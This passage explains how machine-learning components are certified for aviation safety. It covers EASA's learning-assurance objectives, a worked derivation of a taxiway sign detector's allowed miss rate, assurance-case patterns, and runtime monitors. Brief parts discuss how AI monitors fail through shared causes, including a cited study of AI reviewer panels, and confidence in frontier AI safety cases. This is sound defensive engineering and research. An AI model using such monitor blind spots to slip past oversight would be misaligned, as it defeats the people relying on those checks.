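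Explanations also depend on data collected in service. EASA wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output, and wants recordings good enough to reconstruct its inputs and outputs before an accident. The same kind of data can reveal drift, a gradual change in operating conditions. For example, if airports replaced their approach lights with LEDs that looked different on camera, the original test results would slowly become less relevant.

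### What later guidance changed

EASA published its first guidance, for AI Level 1, in December 2021, turning the W-shaped process into objectives for applicants. Issue 02 added a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data and only the test set needs labels. Methods for limiting the generalisation gap are less mature for unsupervised learning, so EASA will at first accept such models only at level D.

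Issue 02 also covers reuse. A manufacturer that adapts a ready-made image model should identify the functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. Deactivating a function is easy when it has its own output, but much harder when it is spread across weights that the model also uses to recognise runways. Approval for one airport does not automatically apply to another, so the developers have to collect data for the new conditions and repeat the verification.

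Issue 02 did not cover reinforcement learning, which entered the guidance only with the proposed Issue 03. It fits the W-shaped process less easily because the data are generated during training. A controller that learns to land in a simulator meets different situations as its own behaviour changes, and nobody can label the correct action at every moment. Testers could treat each complete simulated landing as one trial, so 3,000 independent landings without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. That claim would hold only in the simulator, unless testers showed that the simulator responds to the controller as a real aircraft would.

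According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online explainer on the draft's opening chapters, the draft requires developers of symbolic AI to show that the system's knowledge base is correct and complete, as a counterpart to learning assurance. The explainer also describes a possible one-level reduction in assurance for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 allows no reduction for items within a constituent.

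The formal rules are at an earlier stage. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, which uses labelled data, and unsupervised learning. The comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan found that by September EASA had not yet published its responses.

### Process evidence and the particular network

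Two teams could follow every step of the W and still produce detectors with different faults. Only one of the detectors might respond to motorway lights, for example, even though the teams' plans, training curves and audit reports looked much the same. It is therefore reasonable to object that evidence about a process reveals little about a particular network. The FAA has similarly complained that the draft industry standard focuses too little on the installed model.

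The objection is right about plans and audits, but much of the evidence from the W-shaped process concerns the exact weights that will run on the aircraft. This evidence includes the test scores, the stability and robustness tests, and the comparison on the aircraft's processor. A reviewer who distrusts the developers' methods can still examine those results or ask for more tests.

Those results depend on process evidence. The margin of 1.6 points holds only if the test images are independent, representative, correctly labelled and unused in development. Nobody can establish all of that by examining the network. To interpret a score of 97%, a reviewer needs records of where the images came from, how the developers divided them and whether anyone looked at the test set too early.

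Rare faults are a more serious problem, because 10,000 good test images may not include a motorway at dusk. Tests of ordinary software can miss rare faults too, but regulators have decades of experience with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and no comparable experience with learning assurance. EASA acknowledges that experience is limited, that some methods for the most critical uses do not exist yet, and that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. It therefore does not allow constituents to include items at levels A or B for now, and it expects applicants who cannot fully meet the objectives to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

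For the landing aid, a well-documented test could support the claim that the detector finds 95% of runways within three kilometres in daylight, but not the claim that it never mistakes a motorway for a runway. If the aircraft's safety depends on avoiding that mistake, the manufacturer needs a safeguard outside the network.

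## Building a safety argument level by level

Whether a detector that finds 95% of runways is good enough depends on how often the aircraft can safely tolerate a miss. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to calculate the performance a model needs from the permitted probability of a failure. Its example is a system that warns pilots who are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. Pai found that existing guidance, including EASA's, does not explain how to do this calculation, which gives engineers the numbers for a safety argument that runs from the whole system down to the test images.

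### The system and its safety assessment

A camera on the aircraft films the taxiway. One program prepares the images, a neural network checks each one for a No Entry sign, and another program uses twelve consecutive results to determine whether a sign is there. If so, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.

The number twelve comes partly from the stopping distance. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react and another 20 metres while braking. The network has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the network must process roughly ten images a second.

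Pai took the system and most of its safety assessment from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues. Pilots should see the signs themselves, so the alert is only extra protection in case they are distracted. The assessment therefore classes a malfunction of the alert as minor, with a probability limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai corrects the original study's treatment of a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, because the network can overlook a sign while all the equipment is working.

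Engineers divide the permitted failures among the parts using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the events that could cause it. They normally give probabilities only to hardware failures, but Pai also gives one to the detector's failure to confirm a sign. A frozen network's mistakes are not random, but some images are more common than others. The network's long-run probability of failure in a particular environment is the combined frequency of all the images it gets wrong there.

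### From permitted failures to a miss rate

The fault tree allows the detector four failures in 10,000 flights. An average flight lasts four hours and includes two signs, so Pai halves the limit to two in 10,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign.

The program confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability m, and the twelve results are independent, then

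P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. A miss rate of 12.4% gives almost exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

The designers could also choose a different threshold for confirming a sign:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that cause a failure | Highest miss rate within the limit |
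|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 6 | 8.3% |

Pai reads similar values off a graph. The original study used a different probability distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified. It required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%. By Pai's formula, that combination would fail for four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

A lower threshold tolerates a worse network but makes false alerts more likely. Pai's calculation covers only scenes that contain a sign, which Pai concedes makes the requirements too optimistic. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images without one, independently each time. A set of twelve images would then have about a 0.05% chance of producing a false alert. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 such sets, so roughly one taxi operation in four would include a false alert. A threshold of five would make a false alert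 eight times as likely in each set.

The difference between 10% and 12.4% leaves room for error in testing. Pai uses half of that difference, 1.2 percentage points, as the permitted margin of error and accepts a one in 1,000 chance that the true miss rate falls outside that margin. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent test images. Using the whole difference would reduce this to about 6,600 but leave no spare margin. Pai notes that other statistical methods could need fewer images if their assumptions hold.

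Pai also limits the proportion of misses within a set of twelve to 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. Applying this limit to every set would be a mistake, because a network that misses exactly 10% of images would miss three or more out of twelve, and so exceed 0.187, about 11% of the time. The limit might work better in service, as a warning sign when sets with three or more misses become much more common than that.

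### The argument in five claims

Written out, the argument has five main claims:

1. System: The alerting function is acceptably safe when pilots use it in the stated conditions. This follows if the safety assessment is right, the conventional equipment meets its requirements and claim 2 is true.
2. Constituent: Throughout its ODD, the detector fails to confirm at most two signs in 10,000. This follows from claims 3 and 5 if the confirmation program works correctly and misses do not cluster.
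3. Model: The trained network misses the sign in at most 10% of test images, and in at most 12.4% of images in operation. The first part is a test result, and the second follows from it if claim 4 is true.
4. Data: The test images have correct labels, are independent of one another and represent the ODD.
5. Implementation: The network on the aircraft gives the same answers as the trained network, within a stated tolerance, and gives them in time.

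The constituent consists of the network and the programs on either side of it. In the original study, the confirmation program was part of the controller, so the learned component had to meet a miss rate per image. Pai moves that program into the constituent, which makes the constituent's developers responsible for a failure rate per sign, the figure the safety engineers need.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how to connect such claims when different companies are responsible for them. Each supplier gives a guarantee for its component and lists the conditions on which the guarantee depends. The manufacturer then checks that other components' guarantees cover those conditions. Some conditions are beyond any component's control. For example, an infrared detector of factory workers works only if their clothing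 does not hide their body heat, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear.

Pai's calculation also depends on several conditions. The camera must work and stay firmly in place, nothing may corrupt the images in transit, and the preparation program must not add anything misleading. Other parts of the aircraft can guarantee all of this. But Pai also assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, which no equipment can guarantee. The manufacturer would have to test the detector with similar signs or limit the airports where pilots use the alert.

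The table lists the main assumptions and guarantees where one level meets the next.

| Joint | What engineers at the upper level assume | What the lower level must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| System and constituent | The detector fails for at most two signs in 10,000 wherever pilots use the alert. | The detector stays within this limit inside its ODD, and the system recognises inputs outside it. |
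| Constituent and model | Each image has at most a 12.4% chance of a miss, and one miss does not make another more likely. | The miss rate in operation is at most 12.4%, and developers report any conditions in which misses cluster. |
| Model and data | Test results predict results in operation. | The images come from separate encounters with signs, in realistic proportions and with correct labels. |
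| Constituent and implementation | The installed network behaves like the tested one and processes twelve images in 1.2 seconds. | Differences stay within the tolerance, and the processor keeps up under full load. |

SAE International and EUROCAE describe the constituent as the transition point between conventional safety processes and machine-learning development. Safety engineers and machine-learning engineers therefore have to agree on the number in the first row and the conditions attached to it.

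### A defeater for the system claim

A reviewer could challenge claim 1 by questioning the severity class. A missing alert is minor only if pilots keep watching for the signs, and a pilot who has relied on the alert for months may stop looking. The manufacturer could answer with simulator trials in which the alert sometimes fails without warning, to see whether experienced users still notice the signs. If these users often miss the signs, the safety assessment may have to class the failure as major, which has a limit 100 times lower.

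By Pai's formula, this would lower the limit per sign to two in a million, but it would only lower the permitted miss rate from 12.4% to about 6%. Halving the miss rate makes seven misses about 100 times less likely, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual misses. This is valid only if the misses are independent.

### A defeater for the constituent claim

In practice, the misses are correlated. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, so glare that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the others. Suppose the network misses 9% of images in 99 out of 100 encounters and 90% in the other one because of glare. Its overall miss rate is just under 10%, as required, but it fails to confirm about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

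Pai acknowledges the problem and replies that the formula only sets the requirements. Testers must then verify them on realistic sequences of images, without assuming independence. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between that of a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. Requirements derived from random behaviour are therefore the minimum, and any network that meets them should also meet the safety limit.

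The glare example shows that this reasoning holds only if the testers also verify the limit for the constituent as a whole. They need to test complete encounters in addition to confirming that the miss rate is below 10%. Testing 15,000 independent encounters without a failure would support claim 2 with 95% confidence.

If glare did cause failures, the developers could follow EASA's advice to identify the parts of the ODD where errors are unusually high, and then change the architecture or restrict the system's use. For example, the system could notify the pilot that the alert is unavailable whenever the sun is low and straight ahead.

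### Defeaters for the model, data and implementation

Claim 3 may fail because the test images are too clean. If 5% of images in operation have raindrops on the lens, and the network misses the sign in half of those, rain accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the permitted 12.4%. Pai proposes counting such failures in the same total as ordinary ones, since a missed sign has the same effect whatever caused it. Developers would have to include rainy images in the ODD and the test set in realistic proportions. They could then divide the 12.4% between robustness failures and the rest, although Pai has not yet worked out how to measure the robustness share.

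Whether the 26,393 images can support claim 4 depends on where they come from. A camera that takes ten images a second would collect that many in 44 minutes, but they would show only a few signs in one kind of weather. To make the images independent, testers could take one from each of 26,393 encounters. At two signs per flight, this would take about 13,200 flights, or a month's flying for 220 aircraft each making two flights a day. One month would not cover every season, so the recordings would have to be spread over a year. If testers keep all twelve images from each encounter, the same recordings can also support claim 2, even if the detector fails once.

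The defeater for claim 5 is a slow processor. Suppose the aircraft's computer is busy with other tasks and processes only ten images in the available time, while the program still waits for six detections. Five misses are now enough to cause a failure. With a miss rate of 10%, the failure probability rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, eight times the limit. A test of the installed network on stored images would not reveal this, because each answer is as accurate as before. Testers therefore have to measure the timing under full load. If the computer is too slow, the designers could replace it or confirm a sign after five detections out of ten. The second option would bring the calculated failure rate back within the limit but cause more false alerts.

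### EASA's objectives as evidence

EASA's objectives could supply evidence for all five claims.

| Claim | EASA objectives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System | CO-04, CO-06, SA-01 | The operational domain, the functions allocated to each part and the safety assessment |
| 2. Constituent | DA-03, SA-01 | The ODD, the failure modes and the effect of the six-out-of-twelve rule |
| 3. Model | LM-01, LM-04, LM-09 | The architecture, a limit on the generalisation gap and the measured miss rate |
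| 4. Data | DA-03 and the data management objectives | Records of where the images came from, who labelled them and which conditions they cover |
| 5. Implementation | IMP-06 | The performance of the installed network |

NASA has compiled a similar collection of evidence, mainly for networks that developers train on labelled data and then freeze.

The evaluation under LM-09 gives the manufacturer a miss rate, but only the safety assessment under SA-01 can show whether that rate is low enough. To connect the two, EASA suggests that developers list the constituent's failure modes, choose suitable measures of performance and convert the results into a probability for each failure mode. They then add a margin for the generalisation gap and work out how later processing, such as the six-out-of-twelve rule, changes the probability. Finally, they study the cases with high errors and write the safety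 requirements.

Most of these steps run upwards, from measured performance to the probability of a failure, whereas Pai's calculation runs downwards. A project needs both. Before training, developers use the downward calculation to work out that they need a miss rate of 10%. Afterwards, they use the upward one to check whether the finished detector stays within two failures in 10,000. If the margins are too large, EASA suggests tightening the constraints on the learning process or changing the system's architecture. It also acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

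EASA also divides responsibility for uncertainty between the levels. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set has no snow-covered signs. Developers can add some, and learning assurance covers this work. More images will not remove random noise from the camera, but developers should reduce it as far as is practical, and safety engineers should assess how the remaining noise affects the whole system.

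Two more objectives keep the argument valid after approval. Under SA-02, the applicant decides which data to record in service, and under SA-03, it sets thresholds for checking that the design assumptions still hold. For the alert, one such assumption is an average of two signs per flight. If airlines used the system at larger airports and encountered an average of six signs per flight, the detector could meet its limit for each sign and still cause three times as many failures per flight as the safety assessment allows.

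### Reusable patterns and AMLAS

Every safety argument about a learned component needs claims about requirements, data, training and testing, so engineers have written reusable versions of these claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish a template, a blueprint for a whole safety case, from a pattern, an argument fragment for one recurring problem. They mention earlier patterns for data quality, model training, runtime monitoring and robustness testing.

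The best-known set for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages. For each stage, it describes what engineers should do, what records they should produce and how to turn those records into an argument. The table applies the stages to the alerting system.

| AMLAS stage | What the argument has to show | In the alerting system |
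|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements given to the component suit the system and its environment. | The detector may fail for two signs in 10,000. |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model's requirements follow from those of the component and cover both performance and robustness. | The network may miss 10% of images, including rainy ones. |
| 3. Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. | The images come from separate encounters in all the stated conditions. |
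| 4. Model learning | Developers chose and trained a suitable model. | Records explain why the developers preferred this network to others. |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers have not seen. | Independent testers use the 26,393 images. |
| 6. Model deployment | The model works in the real system, and the system can cope with its errors. | Testers measure the timing and run complete encounters on the aircraft's computer. |

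Each pattern is an argument with blanks. The verification pattern, for example, contains a claim that a named model satisfies its safety requirements when tested on a named set of data. The engineers fill in the names, attach their results and justify the choice of tests. They can then join the six completed patterns into a safety case for the learned component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole system.

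AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that system engineers have already given to the component. In the second stage, engineers must justify how they derive the model's requirement from it, but AMLAS does not provide a formula for doing so. Pai makes a similar criticism of earlier research on pedestrian detection, some of it by members of the York group. That research gives sensible requirements and reasons for choosing them, but little explanation of how the numbers follow from safety objectives. Pai's derivation could provide the missing formula for the alerting system, but a component that produces a continuous value, such as a distance, would need a different calculation.

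Dong and colleagues offer templates for claims about probability. They look for hazards systematically, use fault trees to divide the system's safety target among its parts, and check the target against existing principles, such as the principle that a system with AI should be at least as safe overall as one without it. For an image classifier, they then divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate how often the system will meet inputs from each region and what fraction of those inputs the network will misclassify. They multiply the two estimates for each region and add up the results to get the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. Engineers have to defend each estimate separately, so a reviewer who doubts how often glare occurs can recalculate the result with a different frequency.

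Patterns save work and make it harder to forget a claim. However, a completed pattern looks just as convincing when the evidence is weak. For example, an engineer could enter "26,393 images" in the verification pattern without mentioning that they all came from one afternoon.

### Whether EASA requires an assurance case

For aircraft, EASA's Issue 02 calls for a safety assessment under SA-01 but does not ask applicants to present it as an assurance case. Its safety assessment chapter mentions a "safety case" only in passing, as something monitoring functions can contribute to.

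EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 and its summary of NPA 2025-07 do not mention such a requirement either. Both are short, so the drafts themselves may contain one, and EASA could still add one before adopting the final texts.

Even so, applicants will probably have to explain their reasoning. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests questions for regulators to ask, including "How is the evidence linked to the safety assessment?" To answer that about the sign detector, a manufacturer would almost certainly have to explain how a 10% miss rate per image leads to two failures in 10,000 signs, and that explanation would be a safety argument even if it weren't called an assurance case.

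Air traffic service providers already have such a requirement. Issue 02 refers them to rule ATS.OR.205 in Regulation (EU) 2017/373. A provider that changes its system, with or without AI, must give "a complete, documented and valid argument" that the system will satisfy its safety criteria. If an airport's control tower used a similar network to spot aircraft passing No Entry signs, the service provider would need an explicit argument, while the manufacturer of the aircraft system could work through EASA's objectives.

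### Explicit arguments or fixed objectives

Adler and Klaes argue for explicit safety arguments by examining the safety standards for industrial machinery. These standards use safety integrity levels, which resemble development assurance levels, and list suitable measures for each level. The strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. According to Adler and Klaes, learned models for common classification tasks are wrong between one time in ten and one time in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the best available measures. A table of measures for AI would therefore imply a level of reliability that the measures cannot achieve. Adler and Klaes also point out that the standards never state how effective the measures for ordinary software are, so nobody can say how effective an equivalent measure for AI would have to be.

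They propose that developers both choose the measures for each system and argue that these are sufficient. The car industry has moved in this direction. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, as quoted in slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs. The document instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument.

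Supporters of fixed objectives can point to the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. A list of objectives at least requires developers to do work they might have preferred to skip, and lets a regulator compare applicants.

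A well-constructed argument can also address the wrong claim. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) use "semantic gap" for a difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. Such gaps are hard to avoid in a complex environment, and they reduce confidence that the claims in an assurance case reflect the system's actual safety. For instance, if nobody considered temporary No Entry signs on construction barriers, all five claims about the detector might be true only of permanent signs. Fixed objectives have the same weakness, because developers would write the ODD and collect the images with only permanent signs in mind.

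The choice also depends on how specific the objectives can be. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as technology-independent. This makes them useful for many kinds of AI, but they cannot include a number such as the 10% miss rate, which depends on the taxiing speed, the number of images and the confirmation rule. Each applicant has to derive its own numbers, and a regulator can check them only if the applicant shows the derivation.

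For the sign detector, fixed objectives work well within a level. Companies don't each need to argue afresh that they should keep test images out of the training set or control versions of the network. The serious defeaters arise between levels. A network can meet its 10% requirement and still fail 50 times too often because of glare, or become unsafe because a processor drops two images out of twelve. EASA's steps under SA-01 might lead a careful applicant to both problems. A written list of what each level assumes about the one below would make such problems much easier for a reviewer to find, and would add only a few pages to the records EASA already expects.

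## When separately argued levels do not add up

Dividing a safety argument into levels assumes that sound arguments about the system, the constituent, the model, the data and the implementation make a sound whole. This follows if every assumption behind every argument holds at the same time, so a written list of what each level assumes is useful only if somebody checks the assumptions together. In practice, each team works with probabilities, judgements and data from a particular period, and the combined argument may fail even when no team has made a mistake. Failures at two levels can share a cause, small doubts can accumulate, and operating conditions or the model itself can change after approval.

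### Runtime monitors and backups

When the evidence about a network is not strong enough, designers can add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the network in operation and can switch to a backup. For the landing aid, a conventional program could compare the runway detector's output with the aircraft's satellite position and a stored map of runways. If the detector identified a motorway as a runway, the monitor would switch to a simpler warning that uses only position and height.

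Simplex is a well-known version of this arrangement. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for such a design in self-driving cars. The proof assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain. The safety layer may use the output of a learned component, such as a lane detector, only if that component is independent of the function being guarded. Engineers who rely on the proof have to argue that both conditions hold in their system.

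John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, want to base most of the safety argument on guards of this kind. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the principle that engineers should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with several layers of simpler guards. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI", and argues that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy usually provides little credible assurance.

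They acknowledge a difficulty with their approach, which is that a guard often has to perceive the same scene as the component it guards, and perception is hard without AI. The landing aid's monitor avoids this problem by using a map, since runways don't move. A monitor for the taxiway sign detector could not use a map to find a temporary sign on a construction barrier, so it might need its own neural network, and engineers would have to provide evidence for that network too. Guards can therefore reduce how much a safety argument depends on learning assurance, but they often can't replace it.

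### Failures with a shared cause

Some invented figures show how much depends on the independence of the model and its monitor. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those failures. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the reasons for the model's failures, a failure gets past both once in 100,000 uses. Now suppose that a tenth of the model's failures come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as ice on a camera that they share. The probability of an undetected failure is then

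0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about one in 9,000 uses, which is eleven times as often. Improving the monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every failure that did not involve ice, one use in 10,000 would still go wrong.

The monitor's developers might honestly report a miss rate of one in 100 if none of their tests included ice. Testing the monitor on the model's real failures would address this, because the result would include the effect of any shared cause. But to support a miss rate below one in 100 with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 300 failures in a row. The model fails only once in 1,000 uses, so testers would need about 300,000 representative uses to collect that many failures.

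Engineers would need to test the model and monitor together over 300,000 uses to show that undetected failures occur less than once in 100,000 uses. Arguing about the two separately saves testing only if engineers assume that the two fail independently, and checking that assumption would take the testing they hoped to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against relying on independence that nobody can validate.

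Engineers can look for particular shared causes instead. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) studied panels of three AI reviewers that decide by majority. On unsafe tasks, a panel normally failed 0.4% of the time, but a shared fault in what the reviewers observed raised this to 99.6%. That fault made each reviewer wrong more than 90% of the time, so the result does not show how much harm a typical shared fault would do. But once the researchers took the fault into account, they could treat the reviewers as independent and predict the panel's failure rate to within about 1.1 percentage points. Engineers could similarly calculate separate failure rates for clear and icy cameras and weight them by how often each condition occurs, although this method covers only the shared causes that someone has thought of.

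The best design solution is to give the monitor different information from the function it checks. Ice on the camera would not affect a monitor that uses satellite position and a map, although the two functions could still share a power supply.

Dependence does less harm when a joint failure is only one of several ways an accident can happen. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled self-driving cars whose driving software was more likely to fail after their perception had failed, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in some experiments. This had little effect on safety because perception rarely failed. The same reasoning does not apply to a monitor, which matters only when the model has already failed.

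### What must be argued about the monitor

A monitor also has to detect dangers to the whole system early enough for the pilot to act. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing methods for looking for wrong predictions instead. For the landing aid, failing to detect a runway is harmless while the aircraft is high but causes a false warning when it is low, so the monitor has to take height into account. If the monitor needs two seconds to confirm a failure, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 140 metres of the approach before the pilot can react.

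False alarms are another drawback. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability. The table applies simplified versions of these measures to the invented figures above, with a false alarm rate, also invented, of one in 200 uses.

| Measure, per 100,000 uses | Monitor independent of model | A tenth of failures blind the monitor |
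|---|---|---|
| Safety gain: failures the monitor catches | 99 | 89 |
| Residual hazard: failures it misses | 1 | 11 |
| Availability cost: false alarms | 500 | 500 |

The shared cause reduces the safety gain by only a tenth, so a manufacturer that reported this measure alone would make the monitor look almost as good as before. About five in six alarms are false in both columns, so pilots might learn to ignore the alarms.

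Finally, the backup has to be available when the monitor triggers it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US investigators found that the car detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not correctly predict her path. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have served as a backup, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving.

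### Doubt that accumulates

The argument about the taxiway sign detector depends on all five of its main claims. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If at most one claim can be false at a time, the five 5% doubts add up to 25%, which leaves 75% confidence. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the reviewer would need to be about 99% confident in each claim.

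Here, unlike with the monitor, dependence between the claims helps. If the same circumstances would make all five claims false, overall confidence stays at 95%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that it is better for failures to occur together when any one of them is enough to cause harm, because harm then occurs on fewer occasions, but worse when harm requires every safeguard to fail.

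The 77% is the reviewer's confidence in the argument that the detector fails to confirm at most two signs in 10,000, not the share of signs it detects. That leaves a 23% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the detector might fail for one sign in 100, as it did when glare made its misses cluster. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected failure rate of about 25 in 10,000, or 12 times the limit. Nearly all of that would come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

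Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, made a similar calculation for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They examined one fragment of a safety case, the claim that developers could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Being 95% confident in that claim required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They expect such figures to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

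Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed the two rules that Barrett and colleagues used, multiplying confidences and adding doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend them for general use, because they give low results for almost any argument, whatever its structure. Their new method chooses a rule according to how the claims are related:

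| Relation between the claims | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each is a necessary step | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts | Five claims at 95% give 77% or 75%. |
| They support the same conclusion in different ways | Multiply the doubts | Testing at 95% and static analysis (examining the code without running it) at 90% give 99.5%. |
| They cover separate hazards or conditions | Take an average weighted by risk | Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, give 90.5%. |

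The sign detector's five claims are all necessary steps, so the pessimistic rules still apply to them. The second rule is more favourable but, like the monitor, depends on independence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply its result by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent and different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This figure is too pessimistic, because adding static analysis can't weaken the test results. Their rule for overlapping evidence takes the higher of the two confidences, which gives a more sensible minimum of 95%.

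### Disputes over the numbers

Graydon and Holloway, who also reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, are prominent critics of such calculations. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. They found counterexamples to some and objected, among other things, that numbers give a false sense of precision.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the counterexamples, but accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can mislead too, as when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways during planning for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

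The inputs are the weakest part of any such calculation because they are judgements. One competent reviewer might say "95%" about the sign detector's data and another might say 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic of an argument and look for defeaters before calculating anything. They use the numbers mainly to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add. This seems better than using them to set a pass mark, because a comparison can be useful even when the figures are rough.

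*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) takes its numbers from measurements instead of asking people how confident they feel. It studies a network that helps an unmanned aircraft to taxi by estimating, from a camera on the wing, how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. The team used a statistical model to describe the network's error and the uncertainty about it. They then related the error to a claim about the whole aircraft, the probability that it stays within a permitted distance of the centreline. A fall in this probability could prompt a switch to a backup. However, the statistical model is also built from data. Asaadi and colleagues note that learned components may meet conditions that their training data do not represent, and in those conditions the calculated probability could be wrong as well.

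### Conditions that drift outside the ODD

Suppose the landing aid's ODD covers fog and haze, and its developers tested both thoroughly. Several years later, smoke from forest fires becomes common around some airports. Visibility, altitude and the angle of the sun remain within their permitted ranges, so a monitor that checks those parameters raises no alert. The claim that the detector works throughout its ODD may still be true, but the system claim has failed because the aircraft now operates outside the ODD without anyone knowing.

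Detectors for unfamiliar inputs compare each image with the training data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) examines them for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. Simple methods score each image for unfamiliarity, but the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images often overlap considerably. As a result, a threshold strict enough to reject images with smoke in them also rejects many good images.

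It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. Valentin considers a network trained on two features separately but never together. For example, the runway detector's training images may include wet runways by day and dry runways at night, but no wet runways at night. If the detector still works on images of wet runways at night, rejecting them makes the landing aid less useful without making it safer.

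The best response is to use detections to improve the system over time, as well as to catch problems immediately. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends storing the inputs that a monitor flags, labelling them later and using them for retraining. This does not protect the flight on which a problem first appears. It also misses any smoky image that the monitor failed to flag, so developers should also store a random sample of unflagged images.

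Barrett and colleagues propose a separate category, contextual doubt, for uncertainty about surroundings that developers can't control. They suggest monitoring as one way to manage it, but point out that people can't be confident of detecting something when they don't yet know what it is.

### Retraining and changes in service

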